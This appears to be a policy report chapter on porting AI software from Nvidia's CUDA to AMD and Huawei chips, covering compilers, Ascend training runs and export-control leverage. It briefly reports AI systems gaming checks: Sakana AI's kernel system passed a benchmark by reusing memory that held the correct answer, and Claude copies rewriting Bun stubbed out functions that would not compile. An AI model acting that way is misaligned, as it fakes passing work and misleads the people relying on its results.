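### Frameworks and Triton

Most AI researchers write in PyTorch and write little CUDA code. PyTorch passes each operation to a back end, the software for one kind of chip. It has back ends for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple hardware, and one called torch_npu connects it to Huawei's. JAX, Google's framework, passes larger pieces of a program to a compiler called XLA, which can produce code for Google's TPU chips and for Nvidia and AMD GPUs.

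Moving a model that uses only standard operations may require changing just a few lines of code. Hand-written CUDA kernels are harder to move, and leading laboratories use them for the steps that take the most time, such as attention.

Triton, an open-source language from OpenAI, is a more portable way to write such kernels. The programmer writes Python-like code that works on whole tiles of a matrix, and Triton's compiler divides each tile among the chip's threads. The same code can run on AMD chips. It can also run on Huawei chips through Triton-Ascend, a version of Triton that Huawei open-sourced in August 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* (2026). The code may run slowly until someone tunes the tile sizes for the new chip.

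An owner who writes every kernel in Triton can move that code to other vendors' chips, but still needs Nvidia's compiler to run it on Nvidia hardware. Triton's compiler produces PTX, which Nvidia's ptxas then turns into machine code.

Nvidia's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* describes a second path, which Nvidia is still developing. Triton would produce only a description of the tiles, in a format called CUDA Tile IR, and Nvidia's software would assign the work to threads, so more of the compilation would happen in Nvidia's part of the stack. The project is at an early stage. It needs CUDA 13.1 and a Blackwell chip, users have to build it themselves, and it doesn't yet support every Triton operation. Programmers can choose between the two paths for each kernel.

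### Running CUDA programs on AMD chips

Many companies have years of CUDA code that they don't want to rewrite. For them, AMD offers HIP, a programming interface that closely resembles CUDA and is part of ROCm, its mostly open-source counterpart to CUDA. A tool called HIPIFY converts much of the code automatically. Phoronix's *AMD Quietly Funded A Drop-In CUDA Implementation Built On ROCm* cautions that HIPIFY isn't an instant or guaranteed solution, especially for programs that need the best speed.

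ZLUDA runs compiled CUDA programs on AMD cards, so users don't need the source code. Its history shows how fragile a small project can be. According to Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release*, Andrzej Janik started it in 2020 for Intel hardware and abandoned it in 2021. AMD then paid him to revive it, stopped in 2024, and made him rebuild the code it had paid for. An undisclosed sponsor began funding ZLUDA later that year, but by version 6, in mid-2026, that funding had ended too and it was again a weekend project. Janik said he now works on whatever he finds most entertaining, which includes effects in old games.

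Even with more funding, ZLUDA would be of little use to a large AI company. According to its FAQ, ZLUDA doesn't support server-class GPUs because they differ too much from AMD's recent desktop cards.

SCALE, from the London company Spectral Compute, compiles CUDA source code directly for AMD chips. TechSpot describes it as a drop-in replacement for Nvidia's nvcc compiler. Spectral Compute says in *Unpacking SCALE* (2024) that it wrote SCALE without using any Nvidia tools. The company now claims on its website that programs compiled with SCALE run 5.94 times faster than those compiled with HIP on AMD hardware, and as fast as those compiled with Nvidia's own compiler on Nvidia hardware. These are the seller's figures, and a few programs that HIP handles badly can produce a large average gain over it.

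The difference between translating programs and recompiling source code matters legally. Nvidia's licence for the CUDA toolkit forbids users from reverse engineering the output of its tools to translate it for another maker's chips. Nvidia had published the clause online by 2021, but it drew wide attention only in 2024, when people noticed it among the files the toolkit installs. The clause appears to cover much of what ZLUDA does with compiled programs, but it has less bearing on SCALE, which starts from the customer's own source code. A law-abiding company might avoid ZLUDA for this reason, but the clause would hardly deter someone who already had smuggled chips.

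| Route to another chip | What the owner starts with | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch or JAX | Model code | Several back ends, with uneven coverage |
| Triton | Kernels written in Triton | Runs on AMD; Huawei's version recently opened |
| HIP | CUDA source code, after conversion | AMD's standard route |
| SCALE | Unchanged CUDA source code | Commercial product, with AMD support |
| ZLUDA | Compiled CUDA programs | Hobby project, no server GPUs |

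### What AMD's software cost in speed

In December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis published one of the few detailed like-for-like comparisons, running the same matrix multiplications on Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300X. The MI300X's advertised peak was about a third higher, at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second against 989 trillion for the H100. In the test, however, the MI300X reached only about 620 trillion, or 47 per cent of its peak, while the H100 reached about 720 trillion, or 73 per cent.

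A chip may also slow down to limit its power use, so software isn't the only possible reason for the gap. But SemiAnalysis found many bugs in AMD's public software and needed help from AMD's engineers to get good results. Spectral Compute's *SCALE Technical Presentation* (2026) still cited the study in April as evidence of stability and support problems, though the study was by then well over a year old and Spectral Compute had a rival product to sell.

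AMD has since released many new versions. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 7.11.0 release notes* describe two parallel series, a production series for everyday use and a preview series with a new build system. AMD planned to replace the production series with the preview series after mid-2026. That gives customers time to test the changes, but they have to move their software again.

At the measured speeds, replacing each H100 with an MI300X would cut an owner's matrix multiplication speed by about 14 per cent, which they could make up for by buying about 16 per cent more chips. An owner who wanted to avoid a location check might accept that, but a company with no reason to avoid the check would probably complete the paperwork instead.

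### CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA

CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips, does most of the same jobs as CUDA. The table combines a comparison from *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training models that handle both images and text, with the account of CANN in Yu's *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026).

| Job | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Templates for fast kernels | CUTLASS | Ascend C, high-level interface |
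| General kernel programming | CUDA C | Ascend C, low-level interface |
| Ready-made neural-network routines | cuDNN | aclNN |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |

The two platforms have matching parts but aren't interchangeable. *MindVL* reports that adapting CUDA-based training frameworks to Ascend was costly and slow, so its team built a separate one. The paper also gives the Ascend card's memory speed as 1,800 gigabytes a second. An H100's is about 3,350, so that Ascend card would generate text at little more than half the speed even with perfect software.

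Huawei has been opening CANN in stages. In September 2025 it set up a steering committee and promised full open-source collaboration, according to Huawei's *Ascend* (2025). By February 2026, Huawei (2026) described CANN as fully open-source and listed its operator libraries, acceleration libraries, graph software and programming languages. The list doesn't include the driver or the chip's firmware. If those stay closed, customers will depend on Huawei for them, as Nvidia's customers depend on Nvidia.

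DeepSeek made the most useful outside contribution to CANN on 30 September 2026. With Huawei's support, it released a matrix library and a communication library for Ascend, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. The release also added direct Ascend 950 support to TileLang, a kernel-writing language that also works on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek and Huawei had tuned the software on a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips.

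The matrix library, DeepGEMM-Ascend, keeps the package name and programming interface of DeepSeek's existing library for Nvidia chips, so a program that already calls the Nvidia version should need few changes. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* (2026) describes the main purpose of the release as making it easier to switch chips, more than any gain in speed. It also notes that the library works only with the Ascend 950 series and one recent version of CANN, and that DeepSeek ran its published benchmarks on a test kit that isn't publicly available. Few people outside Huawei and some Chinese laboratories have the chips to try it.

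CANN also has a poor reputation. TechRadar reports that a Huawei researcher complained it makes Ascend chips difficult and unstable to use, and that a Chinese developer called work on the 910B, an older Ascend chip, a road full of pitfalls. Huawei sends teams of engineers to help large customers such as Baidu and Tencent port their code, but a small company can't expect that help.

### Large models trained on Huawei chips

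The best-documented case is TeleChat3-MoE, a family of language models from China Telecom's AI institute. The team trained the largest model, which has about 1.1 trillion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE*. Many of them work for Huawei, which fits the account of Huawei sending engineers to its big customers.

Before the main run of one large project, the team compared training on Ascend and on another hardware platform and found that the loss, which measures a model's errors, diverged between the two. They gave both platforms the same starting weights, settings and data. The first loss values then matched, so the forward calculation was correct, and the gap appeared only after the backward pass. By comparing intermediate values, they found that the two frameworks applied weight decay, a routine step that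 shrinks the weights slightly during training, differently. The loss curves agreed after the team fixed this.

The fault was small and would have been easy to miss without a second platform for comparison. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a tiny model on one chip and adding chips and features until a difference appears. A company that gave up all its Nvidia chips before finishing the move would lose its most convenient reference for these comparisons.

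Huawei's own teams have reported large gains from tuning the software for the company's Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that training initially ran at 0.61 million tokens a second on about 4,000 chips, using 18.9 per cent of their theoretical computing capacity. After the team improved the software, training ran at 1.46 million tokens a second on about 6,000 chips of the same kind. Speed per chip rose by about 60 per cent, from roughly 150 to 240 tokens a second.

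More recently, Huawei released openPangu-2.0-Pro, a 505-billion-parameter model that it says it pretrained entirely on Ascend 910B chips. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) treats this claim as still needing validation. Outsiders can download the finished model but can't observe its training. Huawei also says that DeepSeek used its chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's V4 models.

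These projects are strong evidence that Chinese laboratories can train large models without CUDA, but they don't show that Ascend is as good or as cheap to use as Nvidia's chips. Less than a year after the TeleChat3 report, Lava found banned Nvidia chips on China Telecom's network, which suggests that either the company or one of its customers still wanted them.

### Serving a model on sixteen Ascend chips

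Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, describes more frankly what a customer without a large team can expect. Yu set out to run two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One version graded the answers of twenty other language models, and the other handled images as well as text. Both used vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, with the add-on that adapts it to Ascend.

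Neither version worked until Yu had made twelve changes to the add-on's source code. Some faults stopped the program from starting. Another appeared only when the first real prompt arrived, because the software had not set aside memory that the image version needed.

The most worrying fault produced no error message. Yu had split the image model across two groups of eight chips. The model keeps several parallel versions of its intermediate results, but the software merged them into one when it passed them from the first group to the second. It then copied the merged result into every slot, and the program kept running with the wrong output. The developers probably missed this because their standard setup didn't split a model that way.

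Yu also had to switch off two features that would have sped up the image model, because they crashed or were incompatible with how it handled pictures. Under steady load, chips sometimes reported internal errors that crashed the program, so the server needed a watchdog to restart it.

Both versions eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8 per cent on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, and 48.0 per cent on a harder version, at least matching the same model's scores in its original software. The study doesn't include the same job on Nvidia chips, so it can't show how much speed a customer who moved would have lost because of the switched-off features.

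New Nvidia hardware also has software problems. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 60 servers with Nvidia's B200. Early on, Triton didn't support CUDA 13.0, and compilation failed. *SIGMA* (2025), a study of training on newly introduced accelerators, lists a numerical bug in an attention kernel that took four days to diagnose, though it had wasted less than an hour of training. Some of Ascend's problems may therefore fade as the software matures. But B200 users can search years of other people's CUDA fixes, while Yu found little documentation of Ascend's faults.

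### AI-written kernels

AI models could make moving work to other chips cheaper by writing the missing kernels, but early results were less impressive than they looked. KernelBench, which Stanford researchers released in early 2025, tests whether models can write faster GPU kernels for 250 pieces of PyTorch code. A program checks each kernel's output on random inputs and measures its speed. The best models at the time beat PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of the tasks.

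That February, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that it said could speed up some kernels by 10 to 100 times. Users found that one kernel scored well by reusing memory that still held the correct answer from the reference program. When they ran it properly, it was slower than PyTorch. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, removed some KernelBench tasks whose correct output barely varied, since a kernel could pass those without doing the calculation. On the remaining tasks, using a better method of searching for solutions, METR reported an average speed-up of about 1.8 times.

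Models have improved a lot since then but still struggle with less common chips. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) studies kernels in AscendC, Huawei's programming language for Ascend. The programmer has to move data by hand between the chip's main memory and a small buffer, cut the work into tiles that fit, and synchronize three stages of work. The study found that AI models hardly ever got a kernel right on the first attempt, which it attributes partly to how little AscendC code exists for them to learn from. Many of the failed kernels came close, compiling and running but giving wrong numbers.

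The paper's solution is an agent that repairs those kernels instead of rewriting them from scratch. It gathers evidence about which numbers are wrong, proposes a cause and a fix, then tests the result. It also checks for cheating and tests all the required cases, so a repair can't pass by handling only the easy ones. These precautions suggest that researchers have learned from the mistakes of 2025.

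*LiveCANNBench* (2026) sets more than 400 tasks from real CANN repositories, many of which require changes to several files in different languages. It keeps adding new tasks so that models can't have seen the answers in training. Good scores on these tasks would be better evidence that AI can maintain a rival to CUDA than fast kernels alone, because a single kernel is a small part of a software stack. Huawei's decision to open-source CANN also gives future models more code to learn from.

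### What the Bun rewrite suggests about cost

Recent evidence on the cost of rewriting software comes from Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript that is unrelated to GPUs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the work. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

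Sumner spent about three hours working out rules for converting common patterns, then tried them on three files before starting to translate all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it and at least two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning. The first complete draft had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the models then worked through. At one point they began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones, so he had to change the instructions.

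Bun's existing tests made the project possible. They didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, and on Linux they made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner merged the new code when all the tests passed, but users and developers later found 19 new faults, most of them in code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had reason to show its models at their best. But the new version of Bun is in wide use. Willison (2026), a software developer, examined his copy of Anthropic's coding tool and found signs that it contained that version.

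If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, the three in Sumner's estimate would have cost $900,000, so the models did the job for about a fifth of the price. Replacing or porting GPU software may not get the same discount, for several reasons:

- Sumner had Bun's full source code, but cuBLAS and much of the rest of CUDA are closed. Anyone replacing them has to work from documentation and measured behaviour.
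- Bun's tests gave clear answers. Two correct GPU kernels can give slightly different numbers because they add them in a different order. Liu and colleagues accept errors of 0.004 in some 16-bit operations and up to 0.2 in those with very long sums, and a real bug could hide within such a margin.
- A translated Bun only had to be about as fast as before, and the Rust compiler did much of the work of making it so. A GPU kernel that gives the right answer at a tenth of the speed is a failure.
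- Some faults appear only when thousands of chips run together, and few people can afford to test on thousands of chips again and again.

Writing kernels suits AI models well because a program can test each kernel without a human. It runs the same operation in PyTorch on an ordinary processor, compares the answers and times the kernel. The nvdriver project also shows that AI models can help write low-level GPU code.

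Cheaper code would still do little to lower the price of the new chips. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an owner of 10,000 chips would have to spend $30 million on programming and $20,000 on each replacement chip, or $23,000 per chip in total. If AI cuts the programming cost to a fifth, the total falls to $20,600 per chip, a saving of only about a tenth. AI makes more difference to an owner of 100 chips, whose programming cost falls from $300,000 to $60,000 per chip, but that is still far too much, so small owners will move only if someone else publishes a port they can use.

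### Whether leverage speeds up substitutes

Critics of American export controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that pressure on Chinese buyers helps Nvidia's Chinese rivals. Pressure through software could have the same effect. If Nvidia used its driver or licences against Chinese owners, they would have more reason to improve Huawei's CANN software, and Nvidia's leverage would shrink with each use.

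Nobody has tried this with AI chips on a large scale, but something similar happened to Huawei's phones. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted American companies from supplying Huawei, and Google stopped providing its services for new models. Huawei could keep using Android, which is open source, but its new phones came without the Play Store, Gmail, Google Maps and the background services that many other apps need. Phones people already owned kept them.

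Phones sold in China didn't come with Google's services anyway, so buyers there lost nothing. That makes China a useful comparison. The market research firm IDC estimated Huawei's shipments for China and for the world, and subtracting one from the other gives the rest:

| Huawei phones shipped, in millions | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 141 | 125 | −11% |
| Rest of the world | 100 | 64 | −36% |

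Google's withdrawal doesn't explain the whole difference. Some Chinese customers bought Huawei phones out of patriotism, the pandemic hit countries at different times, and from September 2020 new American rules cut Huawei off from the factories that made its chips. Those rules did far more damage to its sales in 2021. Still, foreign customers seem to have cared a lot about the missing software, even though the phones themselves worked well.

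Huawei then built a substitute operating system, HarmonyOS. It announced the system in August 2019, began putting it on phones in 2021, and in late 2024 released a version that no longer ran Android apps. By early 2024 HarmonyOS had 17 per cent of phone sales in China, just ahead of Apple's iOS, according to the research firm Counterpoint. Its worldwide share was only about 4 per cent. So withholding the software hurt Huawei within a year, while HarmonyOS took about five years to become a serious competitor, and mainly in China.

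It's less clear that Huawei built HarmonyOS because of Google's withdrawal. Two months before the restrictions, the head of its phone business said the company had an operating system ready in case it lost access to Android. But Huawei would probably have kept that system in reserve as long as Android with Google's services sold more phones.

The argument that China would have built its own AI chips anyway is stronger. Huawei announced its first Ascend chip for training in 2018 and launched it in 2019, three years before Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 to China. China's government had already made domestic chips a goal of its 2015 industrial plan. American pressure may have contributed to that plan, since Washington had blocked Intel from supplying chips for China's largest supercomputers the same year, but a plan of that size had many other motives.

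The later restrictions increased the number of customers for CANN. While Chinese companies could buy A100s freely, few had a reason to struggle with it. Once they couldn't, some of China's best engineers began finding its bugs and writing libraries for it, as DeepSeek has done. Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had largely conceded China's AI-chip market to Huawei, according to The Daily Upside's *DeepSeek, Huawei Challenge the Software Powering Nvidia’s AI Dominance*. The same article notes that neither AMD's ROCm nor Intel's oneAPI has caught on with developers as CUDA has, although both have had years. Their customers could always buy Nvidia chips instead, so a lack of pressure may be part of the reason.

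A new software rule aimed at diverted chips in China would probably help Huawei little, since it already has the government's support and most of a large market to itself. The risk of pushing buyers towards Huawei is greater in countries where companies still buy Nvidia chips legally and have no domestic alternative. If a licence server failed and shut down legitimate data centres in Malaysia or the Gulf, their owners would have a reason to try Huawei's Ascend chips that they don't have today, and DeepSeek's libraries would make it easier to start.
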